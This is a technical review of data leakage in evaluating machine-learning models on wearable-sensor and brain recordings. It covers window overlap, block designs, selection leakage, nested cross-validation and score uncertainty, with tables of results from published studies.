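Someone who walks steadily for three minutes produces 90 two-second windows that look much alike, even if none overlap. If a random split puts 72 in the training data and 18 in the test data, the model only has to match each test window to another moment of the same walk. In *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Plötz (2015) found that scores dropped significantly when they removed the similarity between adjacent windows from their evaluation, especially for long, repetitive activities.

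EEG has the same problem because of the slow drifts and changes in electrode contact described earlier. It is particularly serious in auditory attention decoding, where a person listens to one of two competing speakers and a model infers which one from the EEG. *CoupleFlow* (2026) points out that the listener usually attends to the same side for a whole trial, so a model that recognises which trial a window comes from can give the right answer without decoding attention. The researchers found no sign that the EEG followed the speech in one dataset, from Nanjing University (NJU), and concluded that any accuracy on it from a within-trial split could only come from the split.

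Splitting each trial in order of time still puts windows from the same trial in both the training and test sets. *NEUROTOKEN* (2026) examined the code of published attention decoders. One program cut each trial into half-overlapping windows, then used the first 90% of those windows for training and the last 10% for testing. Only windows at the boundary shared measurements with the other set, but every test window came from a trial that was also used for training.

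The size of the effect varies. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compared random splits with splits into consecutive blocks for functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Using blocks lowered within-person accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, or 0.3 without two unusual tasks, and the same model ranked first with both methods. These experiments split whole trials, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a researcher splits windows from the same trial between training and test sets.

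### How much scores fall

Jordao, Nazare and colleagues (2018), in *Human Activity Recognition Based on Wearable Sensor Data*, tested seven published methods on seven datasets with five-second windows. Four of the methods were convolutional networks and three used hand-designed features. The team compared four procedures:

- half-overlapping windows, split at random into ten folds
- windows without overlap, split at random into ten folds
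- whole trials assigned to ten folds, then cut into half-overlapping windows
- leave-one-subject-out, with half-overlapping windows

A trial here is one continuous recording of a person, usually doing a single activity. The table gives the average accuracy of the methods that could run on each dataset. The number of windows per trial is the total number of windows divided by the number of trials.

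| Dataset | Windows per trial | Random, overlapping | Random, no overlap | Whole trials held out | Whole people held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 70 | 94.6% | 92.2% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| WISDM | 52 | 88.3% | 86.7% | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| USC-HAD | 12 | 85.4% | 82.1% | 83.1% | 72.1% |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 90.0% | 87.8% | 83.4% | 84.5% |
| UTD-MHAD, wrist | 6 | 38.5% | 35.4% | 38.3% | 27.8% |
| UTD-MHAD, thigh | 6 | 75.9% | 74.3% | 75.4% | 68.6% |
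| WHARF | 4 | 65.6% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 53.6% |

Jordao and colleagues estimate that using an appropriate procedure lowers scores by ten points on average. Removing the overlap accounts for only about three of those points. Compared with the first column of scores, holding out whole trials lowers the average by about 6 points, and holding out whole people lowers it by 11.5.

Even the three-point difference may not all come from leakage, because cutting without overlap also leaves fewer windows for training. On USC-HAD, WHARF and both parts of UTD-MHAD, the methods did better with whole trials held out than with a random split of non-overlapping windows. Training and test windows share no measurements under either procedure, so the lower score with non-overlapping windows probably comes largely from the smaller training set.

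Holding out whole trials lowered accuracy most on PAMAP2 and WISDM, where each trial supplies more than 50 windows. This fits Hammerla and Plötz's finding about prolonged activities. However, PAMAP2 has only 108 trials for nine people and 12 activities, or about one for each person and activity. Holding out a trial therefore usually removes the only example of that person doing that activity, which may be why the result is so close to that of leave-one-subject-out. The 15-point fall from the second procedure to the third comes from both removing leakage through time and losing those examples.

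Tello and colleagues used one dataset, Milan, that better separates the effect of sharing moments between training and test data from the effect of sharing people, because it comes from a single home. They cut its motion, door and temperature readings into windows of 30 sensor events, starting a new window at every event. A random forest had a weighted F1 of 95.2% when they split the windows at random and 56.6% when they kept each day entirely in either the training or the test set. It identified the taking of morning and evening medicines more than 72% of the time with the random split and less than 23% with the split by day. The team also tested a neural network, whose F1 fell from 92.0% to 85.7% on PAMAP2 and from 98.0% to 85.8% on MHEALTH, but those comparisons separated people as well as moments and tested on only two people each.

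### Whether overlapping windows help on new people

Many researchers use overlapping windows because they seem to improve accuracy. In *A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows*, Dehghani, Sarbishei and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do, using two exercise datasets of 17 and 94 people. They tried four simple classifiers with 28 window lengths from 0.25 to 7 seconds, either without overlap or with a new window every 0.2 seconds.

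The table shows how many F1 points the overlap added for two of the classifiers, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours (which labels a window by a vote of the most similar training windows). The ranges cover three feature sets.

| Dataset | Random ten-fold split | New people |
|---|---|---|
| 17 people | +8 to +10 | −4 to −1 |
| 94 people | +9 to +13 | +1 to +2 |

The apparent benefit almost vanished on people outside the training data. The other two classifiers, naive Bayes and nearest centroid, gained about one point or less even with the random split. They summarise each activity by a few averages, so they retain little of any near-copy of a test window in the training data, whereas the first two can match the test window to it directly.

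Overlapping the windows made the stored data about nine times larger and training four times longer. Dehghani and colleagues concluded that windows without overlap work as well as overlapping ones when the model is tested on new people.

Their evidence for neural networks is more limited. They trained one small network, with a single hidden layer, to recognise six exercises in the larger dataset. Overlapping windows raised the share of examples it found for five of the six exercises by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points, which the team called a minor improvement. A larger network might gain more from seeing each movement at several offsets. Overlap among training windows is harmless as long as none of them share data with the test set, so a researcher can train with and without overlap and use validation data to choose between them.

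### Split first, then cut

The safe procedure follows from the order of these steps:

1. Split the recordings by person, or by session if the model is for a known user.
2. Cut each part into windows separately, so that no window crosses from one part to the other.
3. Take the validation data from other whole people or sessions if there are enough of them.
4. If the validation windows have to come from the training recordings, set aside continuous blocks of time and delete every training window that touches one of them.

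For example, a researcher might reserve the block from 240 to 360 seconds of a ten-minute recording for validation. With two-second windows that start every second, the training windows from 239 to 241 seconds and from 359 to 361 seconds each contain one second of the block. Deleting those two windows removes the shared measurements. With five-second windows that start every 0.2 seconds, 24 windows cross each end of the block, so the researcher has to delete 48.

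A wider gap also reduces the similarity between neighbouring moments. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for predicting brain activity from language, compares three ways of splitting recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Scores were highest with shuffled folds, lower with continuous blocks, and lowest when the researchers also trimmed the blocks' edges.

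No single block length is correct. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of animal brain recordings, alternates five-minute training, validation and test blocks with 20-second gaps between them, and reports that scores changed steadily with block length. Longer blocks leak less, but they make the test harder because the model has to predict further from the moments it trained on. A paper that uses this method should therefore give the length of both the blocks and the gaps.

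### A dataset that arrives already cut

Splitting the recordings before cutting them into windows is difficult with UCI-HAR, because its publishers released them as 2.56-second windows with 50% overlap. The supplied split is safe because no subject appears in both parts. But if researchers merge the two parts and split the windows at random, overlapping windows can end up in both the training and test sets, even if the researchers never chose to use overlap.

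Joining the windows end to end doesn't recover the original recording because, as Burzer and colleagues warn, it repeats half of the measurements. If A, B, C and D are successive stretches of 1.28 seconds, the files contain the windows AB, BC and CD. Joined, they give ABBCCD, and cutting this into "non-overlapping" windows produces AB, BC and CD again. A program that checks for overlap by row number will find none. To rebuild the recording, a researcher has to keep the whole first window and only the second half of each window that directly follows it.

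Tello and colleagues found several papers that had discarded the supplied split. Two that divided the windows at random reported F1 scores of 98.1% and 98.3%. A third compared random folds with leave-one-subject-out on UCI-HAR, and the random folds gave higher scores whether or not the windows overlapped. Anyone who needs validation data from UCI-HAR can avoid the problem by holding out some of the subjects in the supplied training data.

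### When the order of an experiment reveals the label

Cutting a recording into windows that share no data does not help if each class occupies its own stretch of time. The best-known case is an influential experiment in which researchers trained models to identify from a person's EEG what kind of picture they were looking at. The researchers showed all the pictures of one class together in a block, and took training and test examples from the same blocks. In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues argued that the models had learned to recognise the block. When they repeated the experiment with the classes in random order, the nine classifiers they used performed at chance.

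Holding out whole blocks would not help, because that would remove a class from the training data. Testing on a second session does not help either if the classes appear in the same order. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) explains that EEG signals change during a session in a way that indicates how much time has passed. A model can use these changes to infer which class was being shown at a given time in the second session.

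*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends the original experiment. It argues that these correlations last for seconds rather than minutes, and that showing mixed pictures in rapid succession suppresses the brain signals a classifier needs. The researchers showed people mixed pictures but gave all the pictures in a block the same label, so a model could predict the label only from when each recording was made. They found that this inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in Li and colleagues' experiment.

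The reply gives reason to doubt that every block design inflates accuracy as much as Li and colleagues found. Rapid presentation may also partly explain why they failed to classify the mixed pictures. But researchers still can't tell from a high score on a block design how much of that score comes from the pictures. Presenting the classes in random order at a slower pace would address both objections.

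Newer datasets have the same flaw. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used EEG from people writing letters, with all the trials for a letter recorded in one block. The model tended to confuse letters that are next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g, rather than only letters with similar shapes. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, those errors suggest that the model was partly decoding when each letter was recorded. The two unusual tasks in *fNIRSAtlas* had a milder version of the problem because the mix of classes differed sharply between sessions, and splitting into blocks did not remove it.

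### Repeated pictures

Showing pictures in random order does not prevent another kind of leakage, in which the same picture appears in both the training and the test data. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024), in *Repeated Exemplar Leakage in EEG Category Decoding*, studied a public dataset of ten people who each saw 72 pictures 72 times in random order. The pictures fell into six categories, including human faces and fruit or vegetables. A model that learns the brain's response to one face can label that face correctly when it appears again, without learning anything about faces in general.

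The team trained six published models in two ways. In one, every picture appeared in both the training and the test data. In the other, the models trained on 11 pictures from each category and were tested on the twelfth. The models' margin above chance was only 0.66 times as large with new pictures as with repeated ones. The highest published accuracy on the dataset was about 54%, where guessing gives 17%, so the same model might score about 41.5% on new pictures. Thirteen of the 19 studies that had used the dataset probably tested models on pictures that were also in the training data.

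In *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, the same three researchers tested whether models memorise pictures. They made 12 meaningless groups, each containing one picture from every category, and trained models to predict the group. Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time, but the models scored between 10.7% and 16.7%. The leak persisted with more pictures per group. On a second dataset, with five groups of 23 pictures, the best model scored 30.6%, where guessing gives 20%. The remedy is to hold out all trials of a picture together.

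### Shared sentences

In brain-to-text decoding, a model tries to reconstruct the words that a person is hearing or reading. Participants in a study often get the same stories, so splitting the data by subject keeps the test subjects' brain signals out of training, but not the text the model has to produce. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* that all existing ways of splitting such data across subjects leaked.

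*Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, shows how much this matters. The team used Narratives, which contains fMRI recordings from 345 people listening to 27 stories. With a subject-wise split, all of the test text also appeared in the training data. The table gives the scores of a published model, UniCoRN, on two measures of how closely its output matched the true text. BLEU-1 compares single words, and BLEU-4 also compares runs of up to four words.

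| What the split keeps apart | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.6 | 15.5 |
| Stories | 26.4 | 1.0 |
| People and stories | 22.8 | 0.5 |

Once the stories were separate, also separating the people made little difference. Most of the original score came from the part of the model that generates text, which had memorised the passages and could continue them from the first few words. The effect of longer training also suggested memorisation. Training one version of the model for 30 epochs instead of 20 raised its BLEU-1 score from 50.2 to 55.5 when the test text was in the training data, but made no difference when the team held out whole stories.

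Yin and colleagues train only on recordings that pair training people with training texts, test only on those that pair test people with test texts, and discard the rest. If ten people each heard the same ten stories, holding out two people and two stories would leave 64 of the 100 recordings for training and 4 for testing, and the other 32 would be discarded. The loss is smaller when people heard different stories, and the team's algorithm assigns people and texts to keep as many recordings as possible. For future datasets, they recommend recruiting new people and giving them new texts for the validation and test data, so that no recordings have to be discarded.

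## Keeping test subjects out of tuning and preprocessing

Even when each person is on only one side of the split and no windows share data, a reported score can be too high because of *selection leakage*, in which the test data help to choose the settings, the network or when to stop training. This is easy to cause by accident with leave-one-subject-out evaluation, because early stopping needs data that the network did not train on, and in a plain run only the test person's data qualify. The researcher therefore stops at the epoch that works best for that person and reports the score from that epoch. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, point to several EEG papers that used the same people for both purposes.

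### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a researcher tries $K$ settings that are all equally good, and each would label 70% of windows correctly across the whole population. On any one person, a setting does somewhat better or worse by luck. Let these differences be independent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A setting's average over $n$ test people then has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{n}$, and the best of the $K$ averages will typically be about

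$$70 + c_K \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c_K$ is the average height of the largest of $K$ draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

| Test people | Best of 5 settings | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.8% | 79.3% | 82.5% |
| 9 | 73.9% | 76.2% | 78.4% |
| 30 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

Any excess over 70% in this table is due to chance. With 20 settings, the excess is about 9 percentage points with four test subjects and 3 with thirty.

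Picking the best epoch separately for each held-out person is worse, because each choice depends on one person. In this example, the best of 20 epochs would score 88.7%. Averaging over more folds would not help, since every fold's score is too high. The effect is smaller in practice because networks from neighbouring epochs make many of the same mistakes, so 20 epochs amount to fewer than 20 independent tries.

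Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, demonstrated the bias on random data in which the two classes did not differ. They tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validation error, and this minimum was much lower than the error on new data. Large samples reduce the bias, but in the simulations of *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, it was still substantial with 1,000 examples.

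Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of the gain is due to luck in real training runs. Their networks were trained to recognise emotions from EEG recorded during film clips. They saved each network after each of 80 epochs and split some held-back clips into two groups. They chose the best epoch on one group, scored that network on the other, then swapped the groups.

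Choosing an epoch from 80 candidates instead of 5 raised one network's score by 6.24 points on the clips used to make the choice. There was no sign of this gain on the other clips from the same session, where the score changed by −1.24 points (95% interval −2.67 to 0.26).

When Suo and colleagues instead trained on one session and chose the epoch on another, part of the gain did carry over to other clips from the new session: 4.47 of 8.06 points on one dataset, 4.27 of 7.95 on a second and 2.75 of 9.08 on a third. Labelled data from a session can evidently help find an epoch that suits that session, but the score then applies to a system whose user has to supply labels. The team tested only people whose other recordings were in the training data, so the share of the gain that is due to luck may differ for new people.

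### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is *nested cross-validation*. The researcher makes the choices on one group of people, computes the score on another, and rotates both groups:

1. Divide the people into outer groups and set one group aside for testing.
2. Divide the remaining people into inner groups. Use one for validation and train on the others, with the validation people deciding when to stop and which settings are best.
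3. Repeat step 2 until every inner group has served as the validation group.
4. Fix all the choices, then score the test group.
5. Go back to step 1 and set aside the next outer group.

The method requires

$$N_{\text{outer}} \times N_{\text{inner}}$$

training runs, or 100 for ten outer and ten inner groups. If every group is a single person, a dataset of $N$ people needs $N(N-1)$ runs, which is 9 × 8 = 72 for PAMAP2 or BCI Competition IV-2a. Trying several settings multiplies the cost again, as Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, notes. With 20 settings, the 72 runs become 1,440.

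In traditional machine learning, step 4 is to take the settings with the best average validation score, train one new model on everyone outside the test group, and score it once on the test group. Del Pup and colleagues argue that deep networks need a different step 4, because without validation subjects, the researcher can't tell when to stop training. They instead keep all the networks from the inner loop and score each one on the test group, which also shows how much the score depends on who was in the validation group.

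In the simulations in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, nested cross-validation gave unbiased outer scores at every sample size. The inner validation score is still biased because it is the best of many, so a paper should not report it as the result. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), networks that predicted emotional arousal from EEG had a balanced accuracy of about 60% on the validation people and 55.57% on the eight test people. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since eight people can easily be harder to classify than average.

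### A comparison of more than 100,000 trained networks

Del Pup and colleagues measured what nesting changes for deep networks. They used public EEG recordings for three tasks:

- telling 40 people with Parkinson's disease from 41 healthy people
- sorting 88 people into Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy
- telling apart real and imagined movements of the left and right fist in 106 people

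They trained four networks on each task: ShallowConvNet, EEGNet, DeepConvNet and T-ResNet, the largest, with over a million adjustable weights in some versions. They evaluated each network in five ways: ten-fold cross-validation split by record, ten-fold cross-validation split by subject, plain LOSO, nested cross-validation with ten outer and ten inner folds, and fully nested LOSO. This took more than 100,000 training runs, over 80% of them for fully nested LOSO. All runs used early stopping. In the three methods without nesting, the team deliberately used the same data to decide when to stop training and to compute the score, so that they could measure the effect of this error.

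With the record-wise split, every network except T-ResNet scored close to 100% on both diagnoses, which is consistent with the identity leakage found in earlier studies. With the subject-wise split into ten folds, ShallowConvNet had the highest median balanced accuracy on Parkinson's disease, at 85.4%, and reached 58.1% on the three-way dementia task.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the median balanced accuracy with plain LOSO. The second is the median with fully nested LOSO, calculated from the percentage changes that Del Pup and colleagues report.

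| Network | Parkinson's disease | Dementia | Fist movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 99% → 88% | 88% → 63% | 59% → 54% |
| EEGNet | 98% → 77% | 94% → 60% | 54% → 52% |
| DeepConvNet | 100% → 82% | 91% → 52% | 59% → 52% |
| T-ResNet | 91% → 70% | 74% → 45% | 49% → 46% |

Someone choosing a network for Parkinson's disease would pick DeepConvNet from the plain LOSO scores and ShallowConvNet from the nested ones. ShallowConvNet has the highest nested median on all three tasks.

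Del Pup and colleagues call ShallowConvNet the smallest network and conclude that plain LOSO favours larger ones. The evidence is mixed. ShallowConvNet has the fewest layers, but for the dementia task the team lists about 35,000 adjustable weights for it and about 2,100 for EEGNet. Yet EEGNet lost more than ShallowConvNet on both diagnoses, and about as much as T-ResNet on Parkinson's disease.

DeepConvNet's median of 100% means that the network labelled every window correctly for at least half of the 81 people, not that it diagnosed everyone. Early stopping on the one held-out person probably explains much of this. When that person is a patient, the validation loss is lowest at an epoch when the network tends to predict "patient", so training stops there. When that person is healthy, training stops at an epoch when the network tends to predict "healthy". Each person is therefore tested on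 a network that suits their own diagnosis, and no single network would do that well on all of them.

Two other results fit this explanation. With ten folds, each validation group contained about eight people, so favouring one answer would help with some and hurt with others. DeepConvNet's median on Parkinson's disease with ten folds was only 53.3%, or 62% to 74% with other seeds. In the fist task, every person performs all four kinds of movement, so favouring one answer does not help, and the losses in the table are much smaller.

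A nested run could also score lower because it trains on fewer people. This is unlikely to explain a 20-point drop in fully nested LOSO, which trains on only one person fewer than plain LOSO, for example 79 instead of 80. It is a more plausible explanation with ten inner and ten outer groups, where nesting reduces the training share from 90% of the people to 81%.

The choice of validation person had a surprisingly large effect. For each test person, the team trained one network per possible validation person, so any two of these networks had nearly the same training data. In the fist task, the best and worst networks typically differed by 20 to 30 points on the same test person. In the two diagnosis tasks, scores for the same test person sometimes ranged from 0% to 100%.

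Selection leakage can occur even when a paper has a separate validation group. If a researcher tried each person for validation and kept the one that gave the best test score, DeepConvNet's median test scores would be 100% for Parkinson's disease, 99% for dementia and 64% for fist movements. Researchers should fix the rule for choosing validation subjects before they see any test scores.

Del Pup and colleagues ran no significance tests, because the folds share most of their training data and the usual tests assume independence. To check whether the plain scores were too high or the nested ones too low, they held out another tenth of the people and compared each estimate with the score on that tenth. The nested estimate was closer on average in 10 of 12 comparisons of ten-fold methods, but usually by less than two points, with a lot of variation. They call this check preliminary. The argument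 against plain LOSO rests more on the known bias from choosing the best score and on the large drops in the table.

### Cheaper choices

For datasets of up to 20 people, Del Pup and colleagues recommend fully nested LOSO, which takes at most 380 runs. For up to 50 people, they suggest testing on one person at a time with ten inner groups, and for larger datasets, using ten outer and ten inner groups. Many researchers can't do this many runs for every network and setting. The table compares how much training four options require for nine people, with one setting and one seed.

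| Method | Runs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fully nested LOSO | 72 | Computing time |
| One fixed validation group per fold | 9 | The result depends on who is in the group |
| Validation windows from the training people | 9 | The choices favour people the network already knows |
| Settings and number of epochs frozen in advance | 9 | The settings may not suit the dataset |

All four methods exclude the test subject's data when choosing settings, so none of them causes selection leakage. The methods that need less computation lead to worse or less reliable choices, which usually lowers the score.

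A single fixed validation group is often very small. *LEAD* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 10% of the people for validation, which is two or three of the 23 people in its smallest test dataset.

Basit, Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *ThinkNet*, measured how well such a small group can pick a network. They used one session of BCI Competition IV-2a and ten types of network. In each fold they trained on seven people, picked a type on the eighth and tested on the ninth. The average test accuracies were:

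| How to choose the type of network | Nine people, four classes | 54 people, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types | 38.3% | 64.8% |
| Best on the validation person | 40.0% | 66.6% |
| Always EEGNet | 40.3% | 67.3% |
| Best on the test person | 46.1% | 71.9% |

The second column shows the same check on another dataset, with five networks whose settings the team had frozen beforehand. On both datasets, choosing the network on the validation person was slightly better than choosing at random, but no better than always using EEGNet. Choosing on the test person would have added 5 to 6 points. Part of that gain could be real if some types of network suit some people better, but getting it for a new user would require labelled data from that user.

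Using three validation subjects instead of one made no clear difference to accuracy (a change of 0.37 points, with an interval from −4.50 to 4.54), but it also left only five subjects for training. For a dataset this small, a well-known compact network with fixed settings is a reasonable choice, and a large search may be wasted effort.

If validation windows come from the same people as the training data, only the test person has to be left out of training. *Subject-Independent Brain-Computer Interface for Decoding High-Level Visual Imagery Tasks* (2021) did this with ten people, using 80% of each training person's data for training and 20% for validation. The stated reason was that a single validation person might have noisy recordings or be one of the people whose brain signals a BCI can't read. However, the validation score keeps rising as the network learns patterns specific to the training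 people, so training may stop too late for a new person. Taking the validation data in continuous blocks reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Freezing a network's settings before testing avoids bias only if nobody tuned them on the test subjects. Basit and colleagues also tested a compact network whose settings they had chosen by training on seven of the nine subjects and validating on an eighth. They then froze the settings and ran leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) testing on all nine, so eight of the test subjects had already influenced the choice. They report this result separately for that reason. The same problem can affect a published network's default settings if its designers developed it on the dataset now used for testing.

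Software can help enforce these rules. In *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026), every row of results has a field that records whether the test labels influenced any choice. The program that builds the paper's tables rejects a row if that field is missing or positive. This guards against mistakes in the code, but not against a researcher who changes the design after seeing the test scores.

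### Choosing a layer of a foundation model

Researchers often *probe* a pretrained foundation model to find out what it has learned. They leave its weights unchanged and train a simple classifier on one layer's output for each window. This adds another choice, which is the layer to use. Probing every layer of a twelve-layer network gives twelve test scores, and reporting the highest is selection leakage.

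Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect with five public models and one of their own. They probed each model with its pretrained weights and with random weights on three datasets, which gave 36 comparisons. For each, they calculated

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

where $M_s^{\text{test}}$ is the test score of layer $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat{s}$ is the layer with the best validation score.

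Choosing the layer on the test data raised the score by 0.034 on average. The largest increase was 0.191, for the EEGPT model on APAVA, an Alzheimer's dataset with four test people. The average increase was about 0.075 on APAVA, and 0.016 and 0.011 on two datasets of imagined movement. APAVA had the fewest test windows, 159, and each person had a single diagnosis. The number of test people can't be the whole explanation, since one of the other datasets had only two.

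The choice also affected conclusions about whether a middle layer contains more useful information than the final one, a question researchers study with probes. In 9 of the 36 comparisons, the chosen layer beat the final layer when the team chose it on the test data, but scored more than 0.01 below the final layer when they chose it on the validation data. For LuMamba on APAVA, the chosen layer went from 0.006 above the final layer to 0.139 below it.

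These figures overstate the luck somewhat, because $\pi$ also includes the loss from choosing a layer that really is worse, which can happen when the validation data come from a few people. In 11 comparisons, a middle layer still won after the team chose it on the validation data.

Jeon and colleagues added two controls that a paper on pretraining needs. One was the same network with random weights. This untrained network matched or beat the pretrained one for three of the six models on sleep staging, three on emotion recognition, and only one on P300 detection, which looks for the brain's response to a rare or important event. Two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average, so a small difference between a pretrained network and a single untrained one is weak evidence that pretraining had an effect.

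The other control was a simple classifier trained on *band power*, the strength of the signal in five frequency ranges. It beat all six models on emotion recognition. On imagined movement, tested within each person, its accuracy was about 0.515, compared with 0.370 for the best foundation model and 0.25 for guessing. EEGNet trained from scratch reached 0.552, so the data clearly contained information about the imagined movements.

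The controls are less informative about models that researchers *fine-tune*, meaning that they continue to train the weights. On one dataset of imagined movement, the fine-tuned CBraMod model reached an AUC of 0.848, compared with about 0.74 for band power. But across all the models and the five datasets used for fine-tuning, pretraining improved results by more than twice the variation between seeds in only 5 of 30 cases. The team used one training schedule for all the models, and tuning the learning rate for each would have added 0.031 on average. A fault in the filters of the team's own model removed most of the signal above 1 Hz, so that model's results are weak evidence about its design.

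### Preprocessing inside each fold

Any preprocessing step that learns from the data can also leak information about held-out people into training. The researcher should fit it on only the training people in each fold, then apply it unchanged to the validation and test people. In its leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) test with 30 people, *Model validation in machine learning* fits every such step on the 29 who are not held out.

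| Step | What to do in each fold |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Calculate the mean and standard deviation from the training people |
| Filling in missing values | Calculate the replacement values from the training people |
| Feature or channel selection | Choose the features again, using only the training people |
| Oversampling a rare class | Add copies or artificial examples only to the training data |
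| Augmentation | Make altered copies only of training windows |
| Decision threshold | Choose it on training or validation people |

Feature selection is the most dangerous of these steps. Suppose ten people each have a diagnosis and 1,000 yes-or-no features decided by coin tosses. The probability that a feature matches all ten diagnoses, or is wrong about all ten, is 2/1,024, so about two features will separate the groups perfectly. A researcher who selects these features first and then runs LOSO gets 100% accuracy. If the researcher instead selects features inside each fold, about four will fit the nine training people perfectly, but each has only a 50% chance of being right about the tenth. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found in simulations that selecting features outside the folds caused considerable bias, while tuning settings outside them caused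 much less.

Oversampling can leak test data into training even with a subject-wise split. Some methods create an artificial window by blending two real ones from the same class. If the researcher does this before splitting, the training data can include windows blended from a training subject and a test subject. Augmentation methods that mix windows can cause the same leak.

In a related technique, test-time augmentation, the researcher makes several altered copies of a test window and combines the network's predictions for them. Razmara and colleagues treat this as a separate and valid practice because no information flows back into training.

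Dwarampudi, Purks and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Framework for Bias-Resistant Machine Learning on Small-Sample Neuroimaging Data*, correctly chose their decision threshold on the training side of each fold. Their results do not support their claim that nesting removed an optimistic bias, because the nested balanced accuracy was 0.66, higher than the 0.57 to 0.59 from the ordinary methods. Something other than leakage must explain the difference.

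Steps that learn nothing from the data, such as a filter with fixed frequency limits, can come before the split. However, a researcher who tries several filters and keeps the one with the best test score has tuned on the test data.

### Using a test person's unlabelled data

Some methods use the test person's recordings but not the labels. Whether this is leakage depends on what data the finished system would have when it makes a prediction, and on whether the paper describes this use.

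Rescaling a window by its own mean and standard deviation is always acceptable, because the system has the whole window when it labels it. Rescaling by the mean of the whole recording is fine for a diagnosis made after the recording ends. It would be leakage in a test of a live BCI, because the rest of the session hasn't been recorded yet. A live system could use the data recorded so far instead.

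Even strict studies use test recordings in preprocessing. Basit and colleagues calculated their normalisation from the training people only, but they removed eye movements with a method fitted separately to each recording, including the test person's. They disclose this, and the method used no labels. Their result therefore applies to a system that can first collect and clean a recording.

*Unsupervised adaptation* adjusts the network to the test person's unlabelled windows. This is legitimate if the paper declares it and compares the method with others that had the same access. The most convincing test adapts the network on an early part of the recording and scores it on a later part. The researcher must choose the settings and the number of adaptation steps without the test labels to avoid selection leakage. A method that assumes every class is equally common in the test data relies on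 information about the labels that a real user might not have.

Pooling the training and test subjects to calculate a mean is harder to justify, because it uses data from people who are supposed to be new to the system. The effect of a single mean may be small, but calculating it from the training subjects alone takes no extra work.

Pretraining can include test subjects' data without anyone noticing. Jeon and colleagues tested six models, five of which had been pretrained on data that included recordings from Temple University Hospital. Two of the test datasets came from the same source, so these five models may have trained on the test recordings, though without the labels. The team could not rule this out, so they added four tasks with data from elsewhere.

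## Choosing whom to hold out and stating the uncertainty of a score

Even without leakage, a score can be far from the model's true accuracy if the model was tested on only a few people. Some people's signals are easier to classify than others', so a model that is right 70% of the time on average might score 80% on one group of four people and 60% on another. This error depends mostly on how many people the researcher tests, and much less on how many windows each person contributes.

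### Four ways to hold people out

A researcher who splits the data by person still has to decide how many people to hold out at a time, and how often. UCI-HAR uses a fixed test group. Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) and leave-N-subjects-out hold out each person exactly once. A researcher can also draw random test groups repeatedly, training and scoring a network for each, but some people may then be held out five times and others never.

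*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) divides the variance of a cross-validated score into *sampling variance*, which comes from which people the study happened to recruit, and *split noise*, which comes from how the researcher assigned those people to groups. Cross-validation schemes that train on the same number of people have the same sampling variance and differ only in split noise, which is larger when some people are tested more often than others.

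Suppose scores vary only because the test people differ. If a researcher has $n$ people and draws $S$ random groups, each holding out a fraction $q$ of them, the theory gives the average score a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1-q}{qS}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores between people. When everyone is tested equally often, the second term in the brackets disappears. The table applies this to nine people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between the average score and its true value.

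| Scheme | Training runs | People in each training set | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed group of three | 1 | 6 | 5.8 points |
| Ten random groups of three | 10 | 6 | 3.7 points |
| Fifty random groups of three | 50 | 6 | 3.4 points |
| Leave-three-out | 3 | 6 | 3.3 points |
| LOSO | 9 | 8 | 3.3 points |

Leave-three-out needs only three runs and gives a more precise score than holding out fifty random groups. No scheme reduces the uncertainty of the score below 3.3 points, because the dataset has only nine subjects.

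The schemes also estimate different things. A fixed test group estimates how well one network will do on new people, which is what matters if the researcher plans to release that network. The other schemes average over several networks, so they estimate how well the training method does with a training set of a given size. A network trained on six people will usually do worse than one trained on all nine, so leave-three-out tends to underestimate the final model's performance more than LOSO does. Saeb and colleagues saw this on UCI-HAR, where LOSO gave a lower error than two-fold cross-validation.

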